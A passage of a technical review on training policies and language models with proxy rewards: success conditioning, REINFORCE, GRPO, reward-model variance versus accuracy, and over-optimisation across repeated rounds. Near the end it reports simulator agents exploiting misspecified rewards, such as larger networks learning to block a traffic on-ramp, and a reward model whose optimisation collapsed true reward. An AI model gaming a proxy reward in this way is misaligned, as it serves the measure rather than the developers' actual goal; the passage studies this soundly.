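Dichotomy of Control, by Yang and colleagues, takes a similar approach. It describes each trajectory's future with a learned code, which must give no information about the next reward or situation beyond what the history and the current action already give. To use the policy, Yang and colleagues sample many codes, estimate the average return for each, and choose the code with the highest estimate. They argue that, unlike ESPER, their method covers random rewards as well as random changes of situation, and distinguishes between behaviours that have the same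 average return. If the code meets the requirement and the networks fit perfectly, the policy's average return equals the estimate.

Yang and colleagues tested this in FrozenLake, a game in which the player crosses a frozen lake and may slip sideways. When the training data came from a player that made 70% of its moves at random, a Decision Transformer did little better than plain copying, but their method still learned reasonable policies.

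### Missing the best policy and making it worse

Conditioning on high returns can fail to find the best policy, or it can produce a policy worse than the behaviour policy. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of both failures. Critics have usually compared the method with the best policy, but for a proxy the relevant question is whether it improves the behaviour policy and by how much.

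They first prove a limit on how far a policy can fall short of the return it was asked for, assuming unlimited data and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step:

shortfall ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

Here H is the number of steps, and ε is an upper bound on the probability that the environment departs from its usual response at any given step. α is the share of the behaviour policy's trajectories that reach the requested return. If there are several starting situations, α is the smallest such share.

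The ratio ε/α explains why high targets are risky. In a one-step task with ε = 0.001, the shortfall is at most 0.012 if 10% of trajectories reach the target. If only 0.1% do, the limit rises to about 1, which guarantees almost nothing. The policy can then fall far short even in a nearly predictable environment, because the few trajectories that reach the target may all have needed an unusual event.

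In the first example of lost return, one arm always gives a return of 1 − ε, and another gives 1 with probability ε and 0 otherwise. If ε is 0.01 and the behaviour policy pulls both arms equally often, its average return is 0.5. Conditioning on a return of 1 selects only the second arm, which lowers the average to 0.01. Conditioning on 0.99 would fix this, because only the first arm gives that return.

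In another example, every return is 0 or 1, so no other target can help. The better arm returns 1 with probability 0.99, but the behaviour policy pulls it only 1% of the time. The worse arm returns 1 with probability 0.01 and gets the other 99% of pulls. Each arm produces half of the successes, so the new policy pulls each half the time. Its average return is 0.5, whereas always pulling the better arm would average 0.99. Yang and colleagues ran versions of this bandit with 1,000 pulls and also found that the policy showed no preference between the arms.

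This is still a large improvement over the behaviour policy. The average return rises about 25-fold, from 0.0198 to 0.5, and after a second round with fresh data the policy would pull the better arm 99% of the time. Russo attributes the known failures of return conditioning to a mismatch between the success criterion and the true objective, and says a faithful label fails only by changing the policy too little. This bandit doesn't quite fit either description. Its label is faithful and its influence is about 24, yet one round still falls well short of the best policy because the behaviour policy rarely pulled the better arm.

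A related practice is to label each attempt with whatever outcome it achieved, then train a policy to imitate the attempts that led to each outcome. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) shows that this does not necessarily improve the policy, and that a simple modification guarantees improvement under some assumptions. Later work on return conditioning includes *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025).

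### When luck plays no part

Thresholding the true return cannot lower its average if three conditions hold:

- From a given starting situation, the actions completely determine the trajectory and its return.
- The state records everything that has happened so far.
- The new policy is the exact success-conditioned policy.

If the starting situation is fixed, a trajectory is just a sequence of actions. The new policy takes each first action as often as it occurs among the successful trajectories. It then takes each second action as often as it occurs among the successes that began with the same first action, and so on. By the chain rule of probability, multiplying these frequencies gives the frequency of the whole sequence among the successes, so the new policy reproduces the successful trajectories in their original proportions.

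If success means a return above some threshold, every trajectory of the new policy has a return above it. The new policy's average return equals the old policy's average over only the trajectories above the threshold. The old policy's overall average also includes any trajectories at or below the threshold, which lower it, so the new policy's average cannot be lower than the old policy's.

Raising the threshold can then only help, as long as some trajectories still pass. Suppose a policy's returns are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they average 0.5. Conditioning on the faithful label raises the average to 0.67. A threshold of 0.5 raises it to 0.75, and a threshold of 0.84 raises it to 0.92. In Russo's bandit, by contrast, even the best threshold raised the average by less than 0.01.

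The second condition is easy to overlook. Yang and colleagues describe a task with two consecutive choices between 0 and 1, where the second choice looks the same whatever the first one was. Suppose the reward is 1 if the choices match and 0 otherwise. Half of the successful trajectories are 0-0 and half are 1-1. A policy with no memory of its first choice copies the overall frequencies, choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability each time, so it matches only half the time, while a policy with memory always matches. Yang and colleagues used this task to refute a theorem in an early version of Paster and colleagues' paper, which now requires policies with memory.

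The starting situation must also be fixed because the policy cannot choose it. If a language model receives easy and hard prompts equally often, most of its successes may come from easy ones, but the new policy will still receive hard prompts half the time. The result therefore holds for each prompt separately. Russo says that successful trajectories and the new policy visit the same situations whenever transitions are deterministic, but this is true only if the starting situation is also fixed.

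For other proxies, the same argument gives a simple rule. When actions determine everything from a fixed start, the change in average true return is

covariance of true return and success label, over trajectories / proxy success rate

When the policy controls the outcome, a positive correlation over individual trajectories is enough for improvement, because the new policy can repeat whatever produced the correlation. Such a correlation was misleading in the bandit whose arms offered either a steady 0.6 or a gamble, because most of it came from luck within the gamble.

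### The same outcomes by chance or by choice

Two tasks isolate this difference. In both, the policy first chooses between stopping, for a reward of 0.6, and continuing, for a reward of 1 or 0. The behaviour policy stops half the time. In the first task, a fair coin flip determines whether continuing gives 1 or 0, as in the bandit just mentioned. In the second, the policy determines this by choosing between two further actions, which the behaviour policy picks with equal probability.

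The returns look identical in the two tasks, and with a threshold of 0.8, all the successes come from continuing and then getting 1.

| What decides between 1 and 0 | Behaviour policy | After one round with the faithful label | After one round with threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 0.55 | 0.555 | 0.50 |
| Policy | 0.55 | 0.782 | 1 |

With the threshold, the new policy always continues in both tasks. It still wins only half the time when a coin decides the outcome, but when it chooses the action itself, it always takes the one with a reward of 1.

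Alignment at the first choice is −1 in both tasks, as it was in the bandit, and Proposition 7.1 correctly predicts a loss of 0.05 from changing that choice alone. But in the task where the policy decides the payoff, the new policy also changes the second choice, which adds 0.5 each time it reaches that choice. It always does, so the total change is −0.05 + 0.5 = +0.45.

Negative alignment at one choice therefore does not prove that a proxy will do harm in a longer task. The action values at the first choice are based on the behaviour policy making the second choice, but the proxy has improved how the policy makes that second choice.

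The policy does not need complete control for the threshold to help. Suppose one of the further actions yields 1 with probability q and the other with probability 1 − q. After one round, the new policy always continues and takes these actions with probabilities q and 1 − q, so it averages q² + (1 − q)². This exceeds the original 0.55 when q is above about 0.66, and the result for the faithful label when q is above about 0.72.

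### Text generation with fixed and noisy graders

When a language model writes an answer without outside input, each token only extends the text, so the text records every earlier choice. The model samples tokens at random, but that randomness comes from the policy, and training can change it. If a grader always gives the same answer the same score, and that score is the true return, a high threshold cannot lower the average return for any prompt with at least one success. Even if the model wrote an excellent answer only once in a thousand attempts, it can learn to write it every time.

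This applies to the exact success-conditioned policy, but a high threshold can still reward luck when a model has to generalise. Suppose the model can either write a careful answer that scores 0.6 or guess between two options and score 1 or 0. For a single question, the exact policy learns which guess is right. But if the model trains on thousands of questions and cannot tell in advance which option is right, it may learn only to guess, and would then score 0.5 on average on new questions.

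A noisy grader introduces luck directly, because a model that repeats a passing answer may fail the next time. Suppose the true return is the average grade, and a grader always gives a plain answer 0.6 but gives a controversial answer 1 or 0 with equal probability. As in the coin task, a threshold of 0.8 selects only the controversial answer, which lowers the average return to 0.5.

Grading every answer five times and averaging the grades would not solve this. The controversial answer would pass only about 3% of the time, when all five grades were 1, but the plain answer would still never pass. The faithful label avoids the problem because it favours the answer with the higher average grade.

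Thresholding can lower the average true score only if the noise distribution differs between answers, so that some worse answers pass more often than better ones. If a grader adds a random error drawn from the same distribution to every answer's true score, a better answer passes any threshold at least as often as a worse one. The average true score then cannot fall, although it may not rise.

Chance also enters when a model interacts with people or software. The same search may return different results, and a user may react differently to the same reply. Paster and colleagues list conversation among the realistic tasks in which chance matters. The guarantee for text generation no longer applies to such interactions, even if the grader is perfectly consistent, because success may have depended on a user's reaction or a search result that the model cannot reproduce.

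## Sharper rewards in language-model training

Developers usually train language models with policy-gradient methods, either after success conditioning or instead of it. These methods change the model in small steps and collect new outputs during training. A sharper reward can speed them up too, but only with a different kind of sharpness.

### From copying successes to REINFORCE

The policy gradient is the direction of change in a model's parameters that raises its average reward fastest. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, estimates this direction from samples. The model writes an output, and the update makes the tokens in it more likely, in proportion to the reward. The updated model then writes the next outputs.

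When rewards are 0 or 1, failures contribute nothing to the update, so REINFORCE also learns only from successes. In Lemma 5.1, Russo shows how closely the two methods are related. Let ρ be the model's success rate, and let the imitation loss measure how poorly the model predicts the actions in its successful trajectories. At the model that produced the data,

steepest decrease of the imitation loss = (1/ρ) × policy gradient

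This follows from the weights each method gives to a trajectory. REINFORCE gives a success the weight 1 and a failure the weight 0. Conditioning on success divides these weights by the success rate ρ, so that they average 1. At the same learning rate, the first step of training on successes therefore has the same direction as a REINFORCE step but is 1/ρ times as long, or 100 times as long for a model that succeeds 1% of the time.

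After the first step, REINFORCE scores new outputs from the updated model, while success conditioning keeps training on the same successes until the model approaches the policy given by Bayes' rule. Russo therefore describes REINFORCE as the special case of success conditioning that replaces the behaviour policy after every step. The difference matters because generating and scoring outputs often takes far more resources than further training on outputs already collected.

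### Variance in place of discrimination

The factor 1/ρ also appears in the definition of discrimination, as the division by the mean. REINFORCE doesn't have this factor, so its speed depends on the standard deviation of the action values, not divided by their mean.

A small calculation makes this exact. Suppose the policy has one adjustable number per action, called a logit, and each action's probability is proportional to e raised to its logit. A policy-gradient step on the proxy raises the logit of action a by

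learning rate × π(a) × A'(a)

If the policy takes all n actions equally often, a small first step changes the average true return by the learning rate, divided by n, times the covariance of Q and Q'. Comparing this with a step on the true reward gives

gain from the proxy / gain from the true reward = (standard deviation of Q' / standard deviation of Q) × alignment

This is Russo's rule without the two means. Making success rarer doesn't help unless the stricter criterion also widens the gaps between actions. In Russo's bandit with one good arm and ninety-nine erratic ones, success conditioning with a threshold of 0.84 gave 2.64 times the gain from the faithful objective. For a small policy-gradient step, the ratio is only about 1.4, and a threshold of 0.70 does slightly better than 0.84.

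The two methods also respond differently to shifting and scaling the reward. Adding a constant to every reward, such as the free star, weakens success conditioning, while doubling every reward has no effect on it. In policy-gradient training, the constant cancels out of the advantages, but doubling the rewards doubles the step. Doubling the learning rate would have the same effect, so comparing the variances of two rewards is informative only after putting them on a common scale.

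### Dividing by the spread within a group

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, sets this scale separately for each prompt. The model writes a group of answers to the prompt, and each answer's reward becomes

(reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Dividing by the standard deviation removes it from the comparison. For large groups and a grader that always gives the same answer the same score, the proxy's gain divided by the true reward's gain then equals the alignment. Since alignment is at most 1, no proxy can beat the true reward on the first small step, however sharply it separates the answers.

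The earlier example with three equally likely actions and two proxies shows how much the method matters. If each action's value is a fixed reward, the gains relative to the true reward are:

| Training method | First proxy | Second proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Success conditioning | 3.33 | −1.47 |
| Policy gradient, unscaled rewards | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| Policy gradient, scaled within the group | 0.76 | −0.34 |

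The first proxy more than triples the gain under success conditioning, has no effect on it under the plain policy gradient, and reduces it by a quarter under GRPO. The second proxy is harmful in every case.

Sharpness matters again under GRPO if the grader is noisy. Random noise in the grades increases the group's standard deviation, which shrinks the step, and a proxy with less noise than the true reward can still outperform it. Very small groups also behave differently. With only two answers, scaling preserves only which one scored higher.

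### Accuracy and variance of a reward model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers cannot ask people to grade every output, so they train a reward model to predict human preferences and use its scores as the reward. They usually judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, or how often it ranks outputs as people would. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that how far apart the scores are is also essential.

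Reward variance measures how sharply a reward model separates a policy's outputs for a given prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two outputs drawn independently from the policy. A reward model that scores three answers 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 can have perfect accuracy but almost no variance. Variance also depends on the policy, because a gap between two outputs adds little to it if the policy almost never writes one of them.

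Their Theorem 1 shows that low variance makes learning slow. The time that policy-gradient training needs to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance over the training prompts)^(−1/3)

Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. This minimum applies whether one measures progress by the proxy or by the true reward. When the variance is low, the gradient is close to zero, and so are the higher derivatives that would let it grow quickly. The theorem assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps. It also gives only a minimum time, so high variance does not guarantee fast learning.

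Theorem 2 compares two extreme reward models for the same starting policy. The first ranks every pair of outputs correctly but gives nearly equal scores to all the outputs the policy is likely to produce, so learning from it can take arbitrarily long. The second ranks almost every pair incorrectly but scores one good output far above the rest, so the policy moves to that output quickly, in time at most proportional to 1 divided by the output's initial probability. Razin and colleagues stress that accuracy is not bad in itself. At almost any level of accuracy, a policy learns quickly from some reward models and slowly from others. This result assumes a simplified policy with a separate logit for every possible output.

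### The Pythia experiment

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with reward models of varying accuracy and variance. Since human grading is expensive, they used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth. "Perfect accuracy" therefore means perfect agreement with ArmoRM, and the results cannot show whether people would have preferred the new outputs.

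They trained five reward models on pairs of outputs that ArmoRM had ranked. The models differed in how many of these pairs were on-policy, meaning generated by Pythia. The rest came from UltraFeedback, a standard dataset of answers by other models. A sixth reward model was ArmoRM with its scores multiplied by 0.001 on half of the prompts. This preserves every prompt's ranking of outputs but removes nearly all the differences between scores on those prompts.

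| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Accurate but flat | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Ground truth (ArmoRM) | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

They then ran six epochs of training with REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt but does not divide by the group's spread. The flat model raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate reward models did. During the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy even raised the true reward faster than training on the ground truth. The lead did not last, because with a proxy the true reward levelled off sooner and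 could start to fall. The policy also had to change less, measured by KL divergence, to reach a given true reward when it was trained on the accurate rewards.

The ground truth has low variance partly because Razin and colleagues scaled every reward to have a standard deviation of 1 over a sample of outputs from many prompts. Each variance in the table is therefore roughly the share of that reward's variation that occurs between answers to the same prompt. For ArmoRM, this share is only about a quarter. The rest comes from differences between prompts, which do not help the policy choose between answers. As with the free star, a developer could fix this without changing the objective, by subtracting each prompt's average reward before setting the scale.

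The flat model is also a special case. It gives an almost normal training signal on half the prompts and hardly any on the other half. GRPO would undo the multiplication by 0.001, because it divides by the standard deviation within each group. The flat model would then be practically equivalent to the ground truth.

### How well variance predicted learning

After one epoch, which covers half of the training prompts, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.834 with reward variance and −0.283 with accuracy on Pythia's own outputs. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.940. This agrees with the bandit rule in one respect, since neither the size of the differences nor their direction is enough alone.

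However, these correlations cover only six reward models. Much of the negative correlation with accuracy comes from one of them, the flat model, which Razin and colleagues built to have perfect accuracy and low variance. The rank correlation between variance and the increase in true reward was 0.714, and randomly ordering six models would produce a value at least that high about 7% of the time.

Repeats with the smaller Pythia-1B gave weaker results:

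| Experiment | Variance and proxy increase | Variance and true increase | Variance plus accuracy and true increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, different initial fine-tuning | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, different ground truth | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, equal average variances | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.81 |

Variance predicts the rise in the proxy much more reliably than the rise in the true reward. In the third row, the five trained reward models had similar variances (0.69 to 0.76), so variance could not distinguish them well.

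The last row is harder to reconcile with the theory. Here Razin and colleagues rescaled the reward models to have the same average variance at the start of training. Theorem 1 depends on that average, yet the variance before rescaling still predicted how much the proxy increased. Something else that accompanies high variance, such as training the reward models on the policy's own outputs, may therefore explain part of the effect.

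The published numbers also allow a rough test of the rule for policy gradients. The fully on-policy reward model has √(0.630/0.256) = 1.57 times the ground truth's standard deviation, so training with it should progress faster at first than training with the ground truth if its alignment exceeds 0.64. Razin and colleagues do not report alignment, but an accuracy of 0.66 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.48 if the two rewards are jointly normal. The predicted ratio is then 1.57 × 0.48, or about 0.76, and it is lower still for the other four proxies. The rule therefore predicts a slight early disadvantage for the fully on-policy model, but the experiment found an early lead. Alignment may have been higher than this estimate, since accuracy ignores the size of the gaps between outputs. In the third row's experiment, where the proxy's early lead was larger, the same calculation gives about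 0.9, which is closer to the observed result but still below 1.

### One reward model, several language models

Reward variance depends on the policy, so a reward model that works well for one language model may work poorly for another. Razin and colleagues prove this in Theorem 3 with a reward that singles out one excellent output. Under this reward, the policy improves quickly if it sometimes produces that output and extremely slowly if it almost never does.

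They also tested four public reward models on several language models. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every language model and produced the largest increase in proxy reward, but it was the least accurate on their outputs and never produced the largest increase in true reward. When they trained a version of Llama-3.2-1B with it, the proxy reward rose by 0.90 and the true reward by 0.27, while the best of the four reward models raised the true reward by 0.32.

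For each of the three language models of about 1 billion parameters, a different reward model gave the largest increase in true reward, though the top two were practically tied for Pythia-1B. The three models of about 3 billion parameters provide less support for Theorem 3, because the same reward model gave the largest increase for all of them. In one case, its lead was smaller than the variation between runs.

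The link between variance and true reward was weaker when the experiment was repeated with GRPO. For Pythia-1B, the reward model with the lowest variance gave the largest increase in true reward, 0.131, compared with 0.080 for the one with the highest variance. For one of the Llama models, all four results were too close to tell apart. RM-Gemma-2B still produced the largest increase in proxy reward, which is consistent with the calculation for GRPO. Because GRPO scales rewards within each group, a step's gain in true reward does not depend on the proxy's standard deviation, but its gain in proxy reward is still proportional to it.

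### A mediocre answer that attracts the policy

A proxy can also speed up learning by withholding credit from answers that are acceptable but not excellent. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* divides the errors in a proxy reward into three kinds, according to their effect on policy-gradient training:

- Harmful errors give a bad output a high reward, or a middling reward that delays progress towards better outputs.
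- Benign errors hardly matter, because they concern outputs that the policy rarely writes or outputs that still score below the policy's average.
- Beneficial errors give a low reward to a mediocre output that would otherwise attract the policy.

The beneficial errors arise because a policy-gradient step changes each answer's logit in proportion to both the answer's probability and its advantage. A common answer with a modest advantage can therefore gain probability faster than a rare answer with a larger advantage.

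One simulation has five possible answers. The best has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and three bad ones have −1. In the hardest version, the policy starts out giving the best answer 5% of the time and the mediocre one 50% of the time, which makes its average reward exactly 0. The proxy agrees with the true reward except that it also gives the mediocre answer −1. The table gives the initial change in each logit, before multiplying by the learning rate:

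| Answer | Initial probability | True reward | Change with true reward | Proxy reward | Change with proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.05 | 1 | +0.05 | 1 | +0.095 |
| Mediocre | 0.50 | 0.8 | +0.40 | −1 | −0.05 |
| Each bad answer | 0.15 | −1 | −0.15 | −1 | −0.015 |

With the true reward, the mediocre answer's logit rises eight times as fast as the best answer's. Because probabilities add up to 1, the best answer becomes less likely. At the simulation's learning rate of 0.1, it falls to about 3% after 25 steps, while the mediocre answer rises to almost 80%. The policy then stalls, because once it nearly always gives the same answer, its reward barely varies and the gradient is close to zero. With the proxy, the best answer rises to about 7% in the same 25 steps and keeps rising.

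The proxy's advantage takes time to appear. After those 25 steps, the average true reward is above 0.4 with direct training but slightly below zero with the proxy. Anyone who compared the two rewards over only the first few steps would choose the true reward, even though training on it later stalls.

Choosing the reward with the higher initial variance would also be a mistake here, since it would favor the true reward, at 0.82, over the proxy, at only 0.19. The true reward's variance collapses during training as the policy settles on the mediocre answer. This mechanism differs from the one in Razin and colleagues' experiment, where the flat reward had low variance from the start.

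The paper proves that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough. If the best answer has initial probability p, training takes at least on the order of p^(−14/13) time to approach the best average reward with the true reward, and at most on the order of 1/p with the proxy. The exponents are close, so the proven ratio between the two times grows slowly as p shrinks. When p is ten times smaller, the first bound is about twelve times longer and the second is ten times longer.

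The result also assumes that raising the probability of one answer has no direct effect on the logits of the others. In a neural network, the logits of similar answers tend to rise and fall together. If the mediocre answer resembles the best one, learning it need not delay progress, and if the two are extremely similar, the policy may never reach the best answer without being rewarded for the mediocre one. If learning the mediocre answer lowers the best one's logit, the delay is even longer.

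The guarantee that errors about rare outputs are benign is also limited to a fixed length of training. The maximum probability those outputs may have shrinks exponentially as training gets longer.

### The same proxy under success conditioning

Applying Russo's rule to the same five answers shows how much the benefit depends on the training method. On a scale from 0 to 1, the true rewards become 1, 0.9 and 0, and the proxy gives 1 to the best answer and 0 to the others. The proxy then has 4.8 times the discrimination of the faithful label and an alignment of 0.25, so its gain is 1.2 times as large. One round raises the average from 0.5 to 0.91 with the faithful label and to 1 with the proxy, because under the proxy only the best answers are copied.

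The bandit rule therefore favours the proxy immediately, but a first policy-gradient step on the proxy makes the policy slightly worse. Under the policy gradient, each answer's contribution to the change in average reward depends on the square of its probability, so the proxy's error about the common mediocre answer outweighs the credit it gives the rare best one.

Success conditioning also avoids part of the problem with the true reward. The multiplier Q/V does not depend on how common an answer is, so the best answer always gains on the mediocre one. Progress is still slow because the ratio of their probabilities grows by only 11% per round. The policy needs 66 rounds to give the best answer at least 99% of the time.

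### Partial credit and all-or-nothing rewards

The same analysis applies to the choice between partial credit and all-or-nothing grading. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* compares the two by training Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, using GRPO with 96 answers per prompt. Each prompt came with two extra constraints from IFBench, a collection of instructions that a program can check, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint satisfied, and the other gave 1 for satisfying both and 0 otherwise.

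The goal was to satisfy both constraints, so the all-or-nothing reward is faithful and partial credit is the proxy. The experiment therefore tests whether a proxy does harm by rewarding a mediocre answer, and doesn't show a proxy outperforming the true reward.

When the model initially satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When the model started out satisfying both about equally often, either reward tended to work well. Two other small models, from the Llama and OLMo families, behaved similarly.

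But the all-or-nothing reward was unreliable. In the main experiment with constraints of unequal difficulty, the model learned both constraints in only about half of the runs and neither in the rest. The reward works only if the model happens to write fully correct answers early and often enough. If one answer in 1,000 satisfies both constraints, for example, a group of 96 contains such an answer only about 9% of the time. In the remaining groups, all the rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing.

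For other pairs of unequal difficulty, partial credit quickly taught the model both constraints while the all-or-nothing reward failed, often because the model gave almost no fully correct answers at the start. This is plausible if the model can learn the constraints separately, because partial credit then rewards progress on the harder one whether or not the answer satisfies the easier one. The researchers chose constraint pairs that illustrated typical behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show how often each outcome occurs.

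One way to combine the two rewards is to start with partial credit and switch to the all-or-nothing reward once the model sometimes produces fully correct answers. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* cites work in which, for models that initially produced almost no fully correct answers, this schedule did better than using the all-or-nothing reward from the start.

### A measure that forgives harmless errors

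Since some ranking errors are harmless, the same researchers propose a harm-aware version of ranking accuracy. The usual measure counts a test case as correct if the preferred output scores higher than all the others. The harm-aware measure also counts a case as correct if every rejected output scores below the current policy's average on that prompt, because training would then make all of them less likely.

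They tested harm-aware accuracy by training four language models with each of 13 reward models, again using ArmoRM as the ground truth. It usually predicted the increase in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its rank correlation with that increase stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

The results for individual models are just as uneven. For both Llama models, choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy would have given the largest increase in true reward, and choosing by ordinary accuracy would have given a smaller one. For OLMo-2-1B-SFT, however, the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy produced an increase 22% below the best available, while the one with the highest ordinary accuracy was 16% below.

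Neither measure identified the worst case. Of the 13 reward models, InternLM2-1.8B-Reward gave OLMo-2-1B-SFT the largest increase in true reward. But when the researchers used it to train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the true reward collapsed, and a separate judge model preferred the trained model's answers to the original's less than 1% of the time. InternLM2's harm-aware accuracy for Llama was nevertheless 0.85, higher than that of four reward models that improved Llama.

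## What happens when the proxy is applied repeatedly

Developers often train a policy to copy its successful attempts over several rounds. After each round, they collect new attempts from the improved policy, label them with the same criterion and train again. Policy-gradient methods use the same reward for thousands of steps. Russo's rule covers only a single round, so we cannot use it to predict where repeated use of a proxy leads.

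### Success rates to the power k

In a bandit, changing the policy does not change any arm's success rate. Each round therefore multiplies an arm's probability by the same number, Q'(a), and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. After k rounds, the probability of arm a is proportional to

π(a) × Q'(a)^k

Small differences in proxy success rate compound over rounds. If one arm succeeds 20% more often than another, ten rounds multiply the ratio of their selection probabilities by 1.2^10, or about 6. With enough rounds, the policy almost always pulls the arm with the highest proxy success rate, whatever its true value and however rarely the behaviour policy pulled it.

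In longer tasks, an action's value changes from round to round because the choices that follow it change. Brun and Sun show that the power then becomes the product of the action's values in each round. Their convergence theorem applies to any reward the developer conditions on, so it implies that conditioning on a proxy leads to the highest proxy success rate available from the actions the behaviour policy already takes.

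They also limit how many rounds this can take when there is only one decision to make. If the behaviour policy takes the most successful action with probability D, the success rate comes within ε of the maximum after at most log(1/D)/ε rounds. For D = 0.01 and ε = 0.01, this is about 460 rounds, although far fewer are enough if that action succeeds clearly more often than the others.

### The hundred-armed bandit over many rounds

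The next table gives the formula's results for Russo's bandit with one good arm and ninety-nine erratic ones, again averaged over the erratic arms' shapes. The behaviour policy earns 0.504.

| Rounds | Average return, faithful label | Average return, threshold 0.84 | Average return, threshold 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5071 | 0.5123 | 0.5052 |
| 5 | 0.564 | 0.790 | 0.5077 |
| 8 | 0.711 | 0.894 | 0.5069 |
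| 14 | 0.890 | 0.900 | 0.5038 |
| 30 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.5004 |

Under the faithful label, the good arm succeeds 1.8 times as often as any other, so its odds against all the others combined are 1.8^k/99 after k rounds. Its probability first exceeds one half after 8 rounds and reaches 99% after 16. The proxy with a threshold of 0.84 reaches the same levels after 5 and 9 rounds, which saves fewer rounds than one might expect from its first-round advantage of 2.64.

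A threshold of 0.96 also improves the policy in the first round, though less than the faithful label does. The return rises until the fifth round, then falls, and by the fourteenth it is below its starting value. At this threshold, the good arm succeeds 17.5% of the time, more often than the average erratic arm (13%) but less often than the most erratic ones (21%). Repeated conditioning moves nearly all the probability to the most erratic arms, and the return approaches 0.5.

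A threshold of 0.95 is close to the boundary between the two outcomes. The good arm still has the highest success rate, so the policy ends up pulling it, but its lead is so small that the policy takes about 22 rounds to reach a probability of one half of pulling it.

### How alignment changes with the policy

The arms' true and proxy values stayed the same throughout these calculations, but their alignment changed because it weights each arm by how often the current policy pulls it.

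At a threshold of 0.96, alignment starts at +0.11. The first few rounds mostly remove the less erratic arms, whose success rates are well below the good arm's, and this benefits the good arm. After five rounds, the erratic arms that the policy still pulls have an average success rate of 17.7%, slightly above the good arm's 17.5%. Alignment is now negative, so the sixth round lowers the return.

A proxy can also lower the true return at first and raise it later. In the earlier example, three equally likely arms had true values of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, and the proxy gave them success rates of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9. One round lowered the return from 0.6 to 0.54. But the arm with the highest success rate under the proxy is also the best arm, so the return rises above 0.6 in the fifth round and eventually approaches 0.9. The result of one round therefore doesn't reliably show whether repeated rounds will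 raise or lower the return.

Another proxy in that example, with success rates of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8, raises the return to 0.84 by the third round, but the return then declines towards 0.8. The later rounds are too much optimisation in the sense that stopping earlier would have been better, but the policy never becomes worse than the original.

When each round keeps a fixed share of attempts, the threshold rises as the policy improves. In the hundred-armed bandit, keeping the top 20% of pulls beats the faithful label in the first round. But once the policy pulls the good arm almost every time, the top 20% are the rewards above about 0.956. The most erratic arms exceed that threshold 22% of the time and the good arm only 20%, so further rounds start moving probability back to the erratic arms. Keeping the top 27% avoids this because the threshold then stays below 0.95.

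None of this can happen when the actions fully determine the true return and success means exceeding a fixed threshold. For a given starting situation, the first exact round leaves only trajectories above the threshold, so a second round changes nothing. Training a language model on a learned reward model is different, because the reward model can give high scores to poor outputs.

### Over-optimisation in simulated environments

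Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, looked for this kind of reversal in simulators of traffic, an epidemic and blood glucose, and in the video game Riverraid. In one Riverraid experiment, the goal was to stay alive while flying smoothly, but the proxy gave too little weight to smoothness. Both rewards rose early in training, but with more steps the proxy kept rising while the true reward fell.

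They also varied the size of the neural network that controlled the system. Making it larger lowered the true reward for five of nine proxies, although the true and proxy rewards were strongly correlated in most cases. Oddly, they list the Riverraid smoothness proxy as harmless in their summary, apparently because they classify proxies by the effect of network size, not training time.

For four of the five harmful proxies, the true reward fell suddenly at a certain network size. In the traffic simulator, only the larger networks learned to block the on-ramp, as the cars did in the test by Laidlaw and colleagues. A developer who followed the trend among the smaller networks would have had little warning of the drop. These experiments are four years old and used much simpler systems than today's language models, but they show the same early agreement and later harm as the bandit with a threshold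 of 0.96.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains why such a turning point can occur. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. The paper represents each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies then form a solid shape with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to the direction in which its average reward rises fastest.

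Suppose training starts inside the shape and follows the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. Eventually the path reaches a face and has to turn, because the policy can't take an action less than 0% of the time. It then continues along the face in the direction that still raises the proxy. After this turn or any later one, the new direction may lower the true reward.

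In a bandit, reaching a face means the policy has stopped pulling some arm. The true reward then rises only if the proxy is aligned with it on the remaining arms. Success conditioning usually shrinks probabilities without making them zero, so its alignment changes gradually, but for the same reason.

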